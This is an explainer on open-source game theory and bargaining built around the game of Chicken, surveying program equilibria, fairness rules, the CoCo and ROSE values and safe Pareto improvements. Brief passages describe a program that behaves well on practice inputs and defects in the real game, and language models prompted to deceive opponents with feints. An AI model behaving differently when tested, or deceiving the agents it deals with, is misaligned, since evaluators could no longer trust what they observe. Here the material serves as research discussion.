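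In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved one of these problems by proving what happens when FairBot meets the lenient program. (They call the two DupocBot and CupodBot.) Swapping the words "Swerve" and "Straight" throughout either program's code produces the other program. In a proof system that treats the two words alike, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. If both programs swerved, the swap would therefore make both go Straight. But the same two programs still meet after the swap, so it can't change what either one does. They must therefore make different moves. FairBot never swerves against a program that goes Straight, so FairBot goes Straight and the lenient program swerves. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof by computer. They worked with the Prisoner's Dilemma,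 but the proof doesn't use the payoffs, so in Chicken FairBot gets 4 and the lenient program gets 1.

### Modal Chicken

*Modal Chicken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the framework of Barasz and colleagues to Chicken. The goal was a program that swerves against its own copy, and swerves against another program only if that program goes Straight. The post defines SwerveBot, which always swerves, NerveBot, which never does, and CarefulBot, which swerves if it can prove that the other program goes Straight and otherwise goes Straight itself.

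*Modal Chicken* correctly says that CarefulBot goes Straight against SwerveBot and swerves against NerveBot. But two CarefulBots crash, and a commenter pointed out that the post is wrong to claim they swerve. If CarefulBot swerved against its copy, it would have proved that the copy goes Straight. The copy makes the same move, though, so CarefulBot would have proved something false.

Another commenter suggested that to deserve its name, CarefulBot should swerve unless it can prove that the other program swerves. Two of these programs do both swerve, for a similar reason. If they went Straight, each would have proved that the other swerves, which would be false. The repaired CarefulBot never crashes, because it needs that proof before it goes Straight. In this respect it is like the agent in the previous section that makes the move with the best guaranteed payoff.

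The table shows how these programs do against each other and FairBot if all of them search for proofs in Peano arithmetic.

| | SwerveBot | NerveBot | CarefulBot | Repaired CarefulBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SwerveBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **NerveBot** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **CarefulBot** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Repaired CarefulBot** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
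| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

The repaired CarefulBot does what the author wanted, but two copies of it aren't in equilibrium, because either player could switch to NerveBot and get 4. Two FairBots are in equilibrium, but FairBot crashes into NerveBot. A program can't both yield to every stubborn opponent and give its opponents a reason not to be stubborn.

Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it and that would defect against an unconditional defector. In Chicken, PrudentBot would swerve against its own copy and against FairBot, but go Straight against the repaired CarefulBot, because CarefulBot yields to NerveBot. PrudentBot would therefore punish drivers for yielding to others, though it too crashes into NerveBot.

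A commenter also considered two repaired CarefulBots with proof systems of different strengths. Each stronger system has an extra axiom stating that the next weaker system is consistent. The commenter argued that the program with the stronger system wins, but later doubted the proof. The conclusion is correct. To go Straight, the weaker program would have to prove that the stronger one swerves, and hence that the stronger one's search for a proof fails. A system that fails to prove something is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. The weaker system would therefore prove that the stronger one is consistent, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't do unless it is itself inconsistent. The stronger system can prove each step of this argument, and its extra axiom rules out the exception. It therefore proves that the weaker program swerves, so the stronger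 program goes Straight.

With the original CarefulBot, the program with the stronger system swerves instead, because exchanging the two moves turns one version into the other. A stronger system can therefore help or hurt a program in Chicken, depending on what the program does when it finds a proof.

The post's fourth program, AstuteBot, is supposed to go Straight if it can prove that doing so would lead the other program to prove this and swerve. The author claims that AstuteBot swerves against itself and NerveBot and beats SwerveBot and CarefulBot, but these claims remain unsettled. One commenter found the program too complicated to tell what it was meant to do, and said its verbal explanation didn't match the formal conditions beside it. The author admitted that the whole post might be nonsense.

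### When the drivers can't read everything

These designs assume that each program sees the other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that get only partial information. They prove that if both players can change their programs' behavior without the other program detecting it, equilibria without randomization produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the original game. In Chicken, this rules out 3,3 but leaves 4,1 and 1,4. For example, suppose Bob's program can only test Ann's on a set of practice inputs. If Ann's program can distinguish practice from the real game, it can swerve in every test and then go Straight in the real game.

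Language models might read programs that are too complicated for formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats the models as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' code. To test how well models do this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed each model 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers had removed comments and replaced revealing class names. It got 84% when they replaced all names with meaningless strings.

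In Chicken, the harm from errors at that rate would depend on how bad a crash is. Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs are both willing to swerve, but each independently misreads the other 12% of the time and goes Straight. If a crash is worth 0, they average 2.85 each, close to the 3 they would get without errors. If a crash is worth −98, the average falls to 1.44.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, a model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Models told to deceive wrote programs with feints, but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, so the results don't show how often models would crash in Chicken.

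Even complete code may not reveal everything that matters. Bob may not know, for example, how bad a crash would be for Ann. If she tells him that it would be terrible, he may use this to demand more. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study programs that can choose what to disclose, as well as how to move, based on the other program. Ann's program could reveal her payoffs only if Bob's program won't exploit that information. This makes more outcomes possible in equilibrium. They mention the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. Under its conditions, no arrangement can both give them a reason to be honest and ensure that they trade whenever both could gain. Conditional disclosure can help with such problems, and DiGiovanni and Clifton show how to implement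 it by extending Oesterheld's simulation.

### Too many enforceable agreements

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a general result about which payoffs program equilibria can support. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary. And each player must get at least as much as they could still get if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

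In Chicken, this minimum is 1, because Bob can harm Ann most by going Straight, and she can then get 1 by swerving. If both swerve, each gets well above the minimum, so programs can enforce that outcome. But 4,1 and 1,4 also meet both conditions.

Much worse agreements can also be equilibria. Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs each go Straight 78% of the time if they recognize each other, and always go Straight otherwise. They crash in 61% of games and average a payoff of 1 each. Neither player can do better by handing in a different program, because the other's program would then always go Straight. Oesterheld says in the interview with Filan that game theorists often see folk theorems as good news, but that he has mixed feelings because "anything can happen". He suggests that there might be fewer equilibria if the programs had less information about each other.

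Readable code therefore helps less in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium without readable code is for both players to defect, and readable code adds equilibria that both prefer. Chicken already has two lopsided equilibria, and readable code doesn't remove them. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which each player makes a definite move is also a program equilibrium, however much the programs can see. For example, if Ann submits NerveBot and Bob submits SwerveBot, neither can gain by switching programs.

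Programs can also generate the random signal that a traffic light would provide. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows how one player can choose a program at random and let the others read the result from its code. In Chicken, Ann and Bob could each put a random 0 or 1 in their program. If the digits match, Ann goes Straight and Bob swerves; otherwise they do the reverse. As long as one of them chooses the digit fairly, the other can't change the odds. Each program goes Straight if the rest of the other's code isn't what they agreed on. If both follow the scheme, they never crash and average 2.5 each, without a third party. But they must agree on the scheme beforehand, and Bob may prefer one in which he always wins.

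The choice of a program can itself become a game of Chicken. If Ann hands in FairBot and Bob hands in NerveBot, they crash. If Bob can publish his program before Ann writes hers, NerveBot earns him 4 and FairBot only 3, because Ann's best reply to NerveBot is a program that swerves. If both can publish early, they are back in a commitment race. Conditional programs can also clash. If Ann's program swerves only when Bob's does, and Bob's goes Straight unless hers is SwerveBot, both go Straight even though each can read the other. Readable code lets Ann and Bob enforce an agreement, but they still need some other way to choose one, such as a shared rule of fairness.

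## Can a shared rule of fairness prevent deadlock?

Ann can make it unprofitable for Bob to commit to Straight even if she crashes into him only some of the time. Suppose she usually swerves for a committed driver but goes Straight with probability q. Bob's commitment then earns him 4(1 − q) on average. If q is 25%, he averages 3, the same as if both had swerved, and if q is slightly higher, he would have done better to swerve. At 25%, Ann averages 0.75 against a committed Bob, which is 0.25 less than if she always swerved.

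The general rule is to demand a fair share and to resist unfair demands just enough to make them unprofitable. An agent who follows it decides which outcome would be fair. If the other side insists on more, she gives in with a probability that leaves the other side slightly worse off, on average, than the fair outcome would have. Yudkowsky expects this policy to remove the incentive for commitment races.

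The rule sometimes requires Ann to crash on purpose into a driver she knows won't swerve. A CDT driver will do this only if she has committed to it beforehand, while an FDT or UDT driver will do it if enough of the drivers she might meet base their choices on how she would respond.

The table shows how the rule works when the crash is worse for both drivers. Some drivers go Straight whatever Ann's policy is. The last two columns show the largest share of all drivers that such drivers can make up before Ann would do better to yield every time, assuming that everyone else swerves if she resists or refuses.

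| Crash worth | Ann's chance of crashing into a committed driver | Ann's average against that driver | Limit if she resists just enough | Limit if she always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 89% | 67% |
| −10 | 7% | 0.21 | 72% | 15% |
| −98 | 1% | 0.03 | 67% | 2% |

When a crash is terrible for both drivers, a small chance of one is enough to discourage Bob, so Ann can accept the risk of resisting even if most drivers ignore her policy.

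Partial resistance also works against threats. Bob's threat to destroy Ann's $10,000 is unprofitable if she pays slightly less than a third of the time. If Bob ignores her policy and threatens her anyway, she loses about $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 she would lose by always refusing. Her policy is better than always paying if fewer than about 14% of threateners ignore it, compared with 10% for a policy of always refusing. In Mechanical Blackmail, publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 too, so refusing about once in a thousand times is enough to make the threat unprofitable. The share of blackmailers who can ignore the policy before always paying becomes better then rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

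### Dividing ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A CDT responder who expects no further games accepts even one cent. A responder who rejects every offer below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4.

Yudkowsky described a compromise in the online novel *Planecrash*, using the example of children dividing twelve sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for splitting $10. If the proposer tries to keep $7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7, so that the proposer averages slightly less than $5.

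| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts slightly less than | Responder's average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% of the time | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The responder accepts with probability slightly less than 5/7 because at exactly 5/7 the proposer would do equally well by keeping $7 or $5. The responder also makes the proposer's average payoff fall slightly further as proposals get greedier, so the proposer always does better by overreaching less. The responder aims to make unfair proposals unprofitable, not to punish the proposer, who may have made an honest mistake.

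*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the rule to threats and to a game of Chicken in which winning scores 5, swerving alone −1, both swerving 0 and crashing −100. Samin counts 2 each as fair, because the drivers can average that by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Against a driver committed to going straight, Samin recommends swerving 97% of the time, which leaves the committed driver with about 1.85, just under the fair 2. The other driver averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving.

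### What the resister needs to know

Bob must be able to predict how often Ann will crash, but not when. If he could foresee each toss of her coin, he would go Straight only when she was going to swerve. In the usual table, he would then average 3.25 and never crash. Ann also needs a way to show that she follows the coin. When a commenter asked how anyone could do this without being accused of gambling with lives, Samin suggested publishing statistics on one's past responses in similar situations.

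She must also know what the outcomes are worth to Bob. If winning is worth 6 to him but she thinks it is worth 4, she will crash a quarter of the time and he will average 4.5. She would have to crash half the time to keep his average at 3. Bob therefore gains by pretending to care less about winning than he does. Samin advises a player who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs never to give in, and a player who knows a little to give in rarely enough to be sure that the threatener won't gain by threatening.

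Samin would treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. When a commenter objected that a driver should obviously swerve for a boulder that rolls into the road, Samin made an exception for natural boulders. Ann therefore still has to distinguish obstacles from drivers who committed in order to exploit her. The commenter also asked for a formal decision theory that implies the rule, and another participant recalled Yudkowsky saying that this was an open problem.

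Repeated offers cause another problem. If the responder judges each offer separately, a proposer can start by keeping nearly everything and improve the offer a little after each rejection. If the responder instead never accepts an unfair offer after rejecting one, a proposer can ask for $9, succeed about half the time and offer $5 otherwise, for an average of about $7. Samin's solution is to reject every early offer and toss the coin only for the final one. The commenter who raised the problem pointed out that people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons, such as having tried their alternatives and found them worse than expected, but didn't see how to allow for this without becoming exploitable.

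### When two honest ideas of fairness differ

The rule grew out of a proposal for people who sincerely disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two players who can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose Ann thinks 12 each is fair, but Bob thinks it is fair for her to get 11 and him to get 13.

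If Ann simply accepted Bob's idea, others would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favored them. But she can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for Bob, because he then gets less than the 12 he would have had under her own proposal. Bob can accept for the same reason, since Ann gets less than the 11 he thinks she deserves. They get 21 in total instead of 24, but without a deal they would have got only 16. (In this game Bob can't quite get 13 if Ann gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

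To find such a deal, each player lists outcomes, starting with the one they consider fair and getting steadily worse for both sides. The players then look for an outcome that both lists allow. The 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea and gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each player should get what the other thinks that player deserves. Ann would get 11 and Bob 12, so only 1 would go to waste. But Bob's payoff would then depend only on Ann's idea of fairness, so he could claim far more than he thinks fair without reducing his own payoff, and even a little spite would give him a reason to. Under Yudkowsky's version, every increase in Bob's claim reduces his payoff.

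Even a small disagreement about principles can be expensive. In the example where Ann and Bob divide $100 and Bob has no use for more than $50, the Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $66.67 and Bob $33.33. If Ann proposes the second division, Bob can accept it slightly less than 75% of the time, so that she gets about $50 on average and he gets about $25. Together they lose about a quarter of the money. Under Armstrong's rule, Ann would get $50 and Bob $33.33, and they would lose a sixth.

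People who deal with each other often might come to agree on what is fair, as the children in Yudkowsky's novel do. A commenter on Samin's post asked whether a player who changes her idea of fairness after many rejections becomes exploitable again. The commenter argued that if nobody changes, complicated negotiations might waste almost as much as outright refusal. Samin thinks that a player facing a real stranger probably shouldn't change her idea of fairness, and certainly not to one that treats the two sides unequally.

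### What counts as fair?

A driver who thinks she deserves to win every time can follow the same rule. By her standard Bob deserves a payoff of only 1, so when he commits, she crashes at least 75% of the time. The rule limits waste only if the players have similar ideas of fairness, so they need a reason to agree on what is fair.

Most bargaining theories begin with a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. In the usual payoff table the drivers are in identical positions, so if a crash is the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend that both drivers swerve. The two solutions can differ when the drivers are in different positions.

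Suppose Ann and Bob can get 75 each, or one of them can get 100 and the other nothing. They can also draw lots between these outcomes, and if they disagree, both get nothing. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 75 each. Now add an option that gives Ann 100 and Bob 70. The Nash solution selects the new option because it maximizes the product of their payoffs, and 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. Bob loses 5, even though the most he could get for any given payoff to Ann is at least as high as before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 77 on average, using a lottery between the new option and the one that gives Bob 100 and Ann nothing.

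Kalai and Smorodinsky criticized the Nash solution for this behavior in 1975. Its own advantage is that removing options nobody would have chosen never changes the result. Bob's inability to use more than $50 therefore makes no difference, since the Nash solution would have given him $50 anyway. Neither property is so obviously part of fairness that we could expect a stranger to insist on it.

Both solutions also favor the player who has less to lose. Suppose that in the usual table a crash is still worth 0 to Ann, who drives a truck, but −98 to Bob, who rides a motorcycle. If a crash is the disagreement point, the Nash solution has Bob always swerve while Ann goes Straight. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him only slightly more, with average payoffs of 3.89 for Ann and 1.22 for Bob.

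### The CoCo value

If the players can pay each other and sign binding contracts, there is a simpler answer. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any such game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If an outcome gives the first player a and the second player b, then:

- In the cooperative part, each player gets (a + b)/2, so both want the same outcome.
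- In the competitive part, the first player gets (a − b)/2 and the second gets (b − a)/2, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

The two parts add up to the original payoffs. The players choose the outcome with the largest total payoff, and each gets half of it in the cooperative part. The weaker player then pays the stronger player the amount the stronger could guarantee in the competitive part. Kalai and Kalai call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value.

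In one example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place.

| First vendor \ Second vendor | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 in total. They could make $680 if only the first vendor went there, and the cooperative part splits this equally, giving each $340. In the competitive part, both would choose the beach, which gives the first vendor a $100 advantage. Adding this to the first vendor's share and subtracting it from the second's gives CoCo values of $440 and $240. The first vendor takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport.

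A longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), finds that the main earlier theories of bargaining with threats all give the CoCo value when the players have full information and can pay each other. The paper argues that contracts and commitments make so many equilibria possible that game theory needs to recommend one. It presents the CoCo value as a natural choice for an arbitrator, or for two players who want to settle a dispute themselves.

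But the CoCo value rewards threats. Diffractor notes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that a player who acquires a free way to do $1,000 of harm to the other can demand $500 for not using it. Pressing Bob's button would cost Ann $10,000 and Bob $500. Bob's advantage in the competitive part is half the difference, so by the CoCo value Ann should pay him $4,750 not to press it, far more than the $1,000 he originally demanded.

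Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only solution with five properties. Diffractor traces the problem to one of them, that a player never loses by gaining an extra option. This is false in ordinary Chicken. If Bob's car never had a steering wheel, Ann will swerve and he will get 4, but if he gains the ability to swerve, she can demand that he use it. Kalai and Kalai defend the property because they think an arbitrator should not punish people for revealing what they can do.

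The CoCo value preserves this property by letting Ann threaten to crash into a driver who can't steer. In the usual table, if Bob's car had no steering wheel, he would have to pay Ann 1.5 to swerve, leaving each of them with 2.5. He would get 3 if he could steer. Few people would think it fair to charge him for a fault in his car that he didn't choose.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor first tried to replace the threats with a fallback that the players would really carry out if talks failed. The fallback would be an equilibrium, and the players would divide any gain over it equally. But in Chicken, they would still have to agree on which fallback to use. If Ann goes Straight and Bob swerves in the fallback, she ends up with 4.5 and he gets 1.5. If the roles are reversed, so are the payoffs. A commenter added that an updateless driver might really go Straight if talks failed, so a fallback in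 which both go Straight is not necessarily a bluff.

In September 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It averages two imaginary games, with a different player moving first in each. The first mover commits to a move and expects the other player to make the best response, but either player can pay the other to do something else.

In the truck and motorcycle example, if Ann moves first, she commits to Straight and Bob would swerve, giving her 4 and him 1. But they get 6 in total if both swerve, so Bob offers to pay her 1 if she swerves too. She still gets 4, and he gets 2. If Bob moves first, he gets 4 and she gets 2, so each averages 3 across the two orders.

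| Solution | Ann (truck) | Bob (motorcycle) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.89 | 1.22 |
| CoCo, with payments | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| ROSE, with payments | 3 | 3 |

The ROSE value does not depend on how badly a crash would hurt Bob, since he would swerve for a committed truck in any case. It also gives him nothing for his button, because if he pressed it first, Ann would lose her money whatever she did next and would have no reason to pay him.

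The result is different for a timer that destroys Ann's money unless she pays $1,000. Her best response is to pay if Bob sets the timer first, but if she first commits to paying nothing, his best response is to leave it alone. The ROSE value averages these two outcomes and awards Bob $500. Diffractor acknowledges that such conditional threats still benefit the threatener, although the benefit depends on how much he can extract and not directly on how much damage he could do. If both sides perfected these threats, who got their way would be roughly a coin toss. Diffractor later reported a replacement that provably resists conditional threats, but said that much work remained.

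The ROSE value has another weakness as a shared standard. When the players can't pay each other, a bargaining problem may have several ROSE solutions, and each player may prefer a different one.

### Punishing overlapping claims

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes a rule for agents who must commit before they see each other's demands. Each agent commits to taking a share of a pie. If the shares add up to more than the whole, each agent destroys part of what the other has taken, and destroys more when the overlap is larger.

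Suppose each side claims 51% of the pie and destroys anything the other takes beyond the remaining 49%. Each also destroys half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both start with 50% and lose a point, which leaves them two points short. Each then destroys another point of the other's share. This widens both shortfalls, so they destroy more, until each has 47%. So a 2% overlap between their claims wastes 6% of the pie.

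The additional punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, someone who claimed 70% would get 70% against an opponent who claimed only 30%, and 49% against one who claimed 51%. Claiming 49% would have earned no more against the second opponent, so the player would lose nothing by claiming 70%. Armstrong's rule has the same weakness. If both sides follow the rule with the additional punishment, the greedy player gets 28% against an opponent who claimed 51%, and the opponent gets 9%.

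The rule works well only when the two claims add up to little more than the whole pie. If both sides claim the same share, the waste is three times the amount by which their claims exceed the pie, so two claims of 60% destroy 60% of it, and two claims of two-thirds destroy all of it. The post's author expects superintelligent agents to anticipate each other's biases and make nearly compatible claims. A pie also allows many intermediate demands, whereas drivers in Chicken have only two moves and can compromise only by choosing at random or taking turns.

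In April 2025, the author added two warnings to the post. The plan required each side to commit before learning anything about the other, and the author had become less sure that an agent could avoid accidentally imagining its opponent accurately. Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, promising to yield to any opponent that had become completely inflexible without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, because by definition it can't have encouraged those opponents. But if everyone adds it, an agent can win by becoming inflexible without thinking about how others will respond. The author now claims only that graduated punishment keeps a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

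A commenter offered another reason to resist an inflexible opponent, such as a rock with an ultimatum, which is that refusing to yield punishes whoever decided to become that rock. If many apparent rocks are former bargainers in disguise, other agents will learn to suspect all rocks, and the disguise will stop working. The author thought this might be the better explanation, but only if simple agents can be influenced by how a more sophisticated agent would respond to them.

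### Does everyone have to follow the rule?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni defines the Fair Policy as making a fair demand and resisting unfair ones. DiGiovanni argues that this policy prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if those who don't will adapt to it.

The first condition would be plausible if all capable agents made bargaining decisions in the same way, but sharing a decision theory doesn't guarantee that they do. There may also be no single best way to bargain, because the best way depends on the opponents an agent expects, and two agents may have learned from different opponents.

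The second condition requires Bob to work out Ann's policy and make his best response to it. Ann deliberately doesn't do the same with Bob's policy, because he could then exploit her. DiGiovanni asks why Ann should be confident that Bob won't reason as she does, ignore her policy and demand more.

One reply is that an agent may know its opponent will reject an excessive demand, either from reading the opponent's code or because most agents it has met accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agrees that these possibilities are important, but answers that a greedy agent can use the same argument. If agents adjust to commitments they can see, a visible commitment to an excessive demand should also make others adjust. DiGiovanni doesn't expect such demands to be normal, since more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but doesn't think we can be confident that capable agents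 will always avoid disaster.

How much this matters to Ann depends on how much she loses by resisting when Bob ignores it. If a crash hurts both equally, she loses at most 1 on average compared with yielding, so she can follow the rule even if most drivers never respond to it. But if a crash is worth 0 to Bob and −98 to her, she must still crash a quarter of the time to hold him to an average of 3, and she averages about −24 against him. She would do better to yield every time if more than about 7% of drivers ignored her resistance. The rule is therefore least useful to people who have much more to lose than those threatening them, and they are the ones who most need protection.

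DiGiovanni also doubts that every agent would agree to use Yudkowsky's lists of steadily worse outcomes. Suppose one AI system, Friendly, shares human values and another, Clippy, doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down to avoid a fight. If both agree to use the lists, a clash becomes less dangerous, so Friendly may ask for more than it otherwise would, and Clippy refuses to take part for that reason. Friendly could promise not to ask for more, but Clippy would need evidence of what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

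## What can agents do when their demands still clash?

Ann and Bob may never agree on who should give way, but they could agree to make a crash less harmful. If they can do this without changing how either bargains, both gain without conceding anything.

Agreeing on a particular outcome is harder. Suppose someone suggests deciding who swerves by a coin toss, which is worth 2.5 to each driver. If Ann and Bob each expect the other to swerve, each expects to get 4 and rejects the coin toss. Even a driver who doubts she will win has a reason to say she expects to. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe both obstacles and look for agreements that don't depend on anyone's prediction of how the game will go.

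A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define the idea for players who send delegates to play for them. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the delegates play game G. Instructing them to play a different game, G′, is a safe Pareto improvement if every player i is certain to value Π(G′) at least as highly as Π(G):

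uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G))

Here uᵢ is the player's own payoff, which may differ from what the delegate is told to pursue.

### Two countries and a desert

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or leave it to the other, and can send either an army or only its leader. A country that sends only its leader loses 5 to one that sends an army, so both send armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Two countries that send armies are therefore playing Chicken.

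Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. The parliaments could tell both commissions to keep the armies at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3, although it is actually worth 1 to each country. The commissions would then face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Demands that would have started a war would now lead only to a harmless quarrel between the leaders.

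Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Neither country then gains by backing out, as long as the original game would have given each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

The example assumes two things about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect what they choose. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. To show that delegates could satisfy both assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine delegates who look up each game in a book with one page for each kind of game and a recommended move on each page.

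Either assumption can fail. The names of the options matter if people coordinate on whichever option stands out, as Schelling observed. And if the delegates can make commitments of their own, an option that is always worse than another in the game itself may be useful as a threat.

### A crash that costs nothing

Suppose a crash is worth −10 each to Ann and Bob, and the other payoffs are the usual ones. They send delegates and agree that if both delegates choose Straight, a harmless contest worth 0 each to Ann and Bob will replace the crash. The delegates' payoffs still follow the original table.

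| Delegates' choices | What the delegates get | What Ann and Bob get |
|---|---|---|
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Ann's chooses Straight | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Only Bob's chooses Straight | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Both Straight | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the delegates would have crashed a quarter of the time, Ann and Bob each gain 10 × 1/4, or 2.5 on average. They don't need to know or agree on this probability, because they lose nothing even if it is zero.

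The gain depends on the delegates bargaining as if a crash were still worth −10. If each chooses Straight half the time, the contest raises each driver's average payoff from −0.5 to 2. But if Bob's delegate realizes that a crash is harmless and always chooses Straight, while Ann's still does so half the time, Ann's average falls to 0.5.

With more cautious delegates, the gain can disappear. In the mixed equilibrium for a crash worth −10, each delegate chooses Straight one time in twelve, and each driver's average payoff is 2.83. The contest raises this to 2.90 if the delegates don't change their behavior. But if they bargain as if a crash were worth 0, they choose Straight half the time, and the average drops to 2, so both drivers would have done better to keep the dangerous crash. The drivers break even with the contest if each delegate chooses Straight about 13% of the time.

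Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that drivers in the original dare win admiration because they risk their lives, so winning a harmless contest may be worth less to them.

### Players who bargain for themselves

Without delegates, Ann and Bob know that the contest is harmless and have no reason to act as if it were harmful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for improvements that rescale each player's real payoffs, so that the players have the same reasons for each choice as before.

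In one example, winning is worth 5, both swerving 3, swerving alone 1 and a crash −9. Bob can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and him nothing. He would never normally do this, because swerving is always better for him. But the players could agree to write "Straight" or "Swerve" on slips of paper, reveal them together and act on the result. If only Ann has written "Straight", Bob concedes and she pays him 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar rules for the other cases, every payoff moves halfway towards 5, and two "Straight" slips lead to an outcome worth −2 instead of a crash. The balance of risk and reward stays the same because the differences between payoffs all shrink by half.

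This doesn't work with the usual table, even if Ann and Bob can pay each other. Both swerving already gives the largest possible total, so it must still be worth 3 to each. Stretching the payoffs around 3 would make swerving alone worth less than 1, and shrinking them would make winning worth less than 4.

Ann and Bob can avoid this problem by involving an outsider. Suppose they agree that if both write "Straight", they will actually swerve and each give their 3 to the outsider. Each is then left with 0, as after a crash, so writing "Straight" is as risky as before. An outsider who expects both to write "Straight" a quarter of the time should be willing to pay up to 1.5 for the right to the money. Ann and Bob can split that payment in advance and keep it whatever happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such arrangements exist for nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can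 vary.

### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one side can make the improvement alone. It can adopt a surrogate goal, which means it starts to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that others will threaten this instead of what it originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year. Baumann calls the new goal a "honeypot" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

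Bob demands $1,000 from Ann and threatens to press the button that would cost him $500 and her $10,000. Suppose Ann comes to dislike Bob burning $490 of his own money as much as she dislikes losing her $10,000. Bob can then threaten to burn the $490 instead. Ann is as likely to pay as before, and carrying out the threat would cost him $10 less, so he should prefer the new threat.

If Ann pays a third of the time, a threat to press the button costs her about $7,000 on average. Judged by her original goals, a threat to burn Bob's money costs her only the payments, which average about $333. Bob can still extort money from her, but she no longer suffers when the extortion fails.

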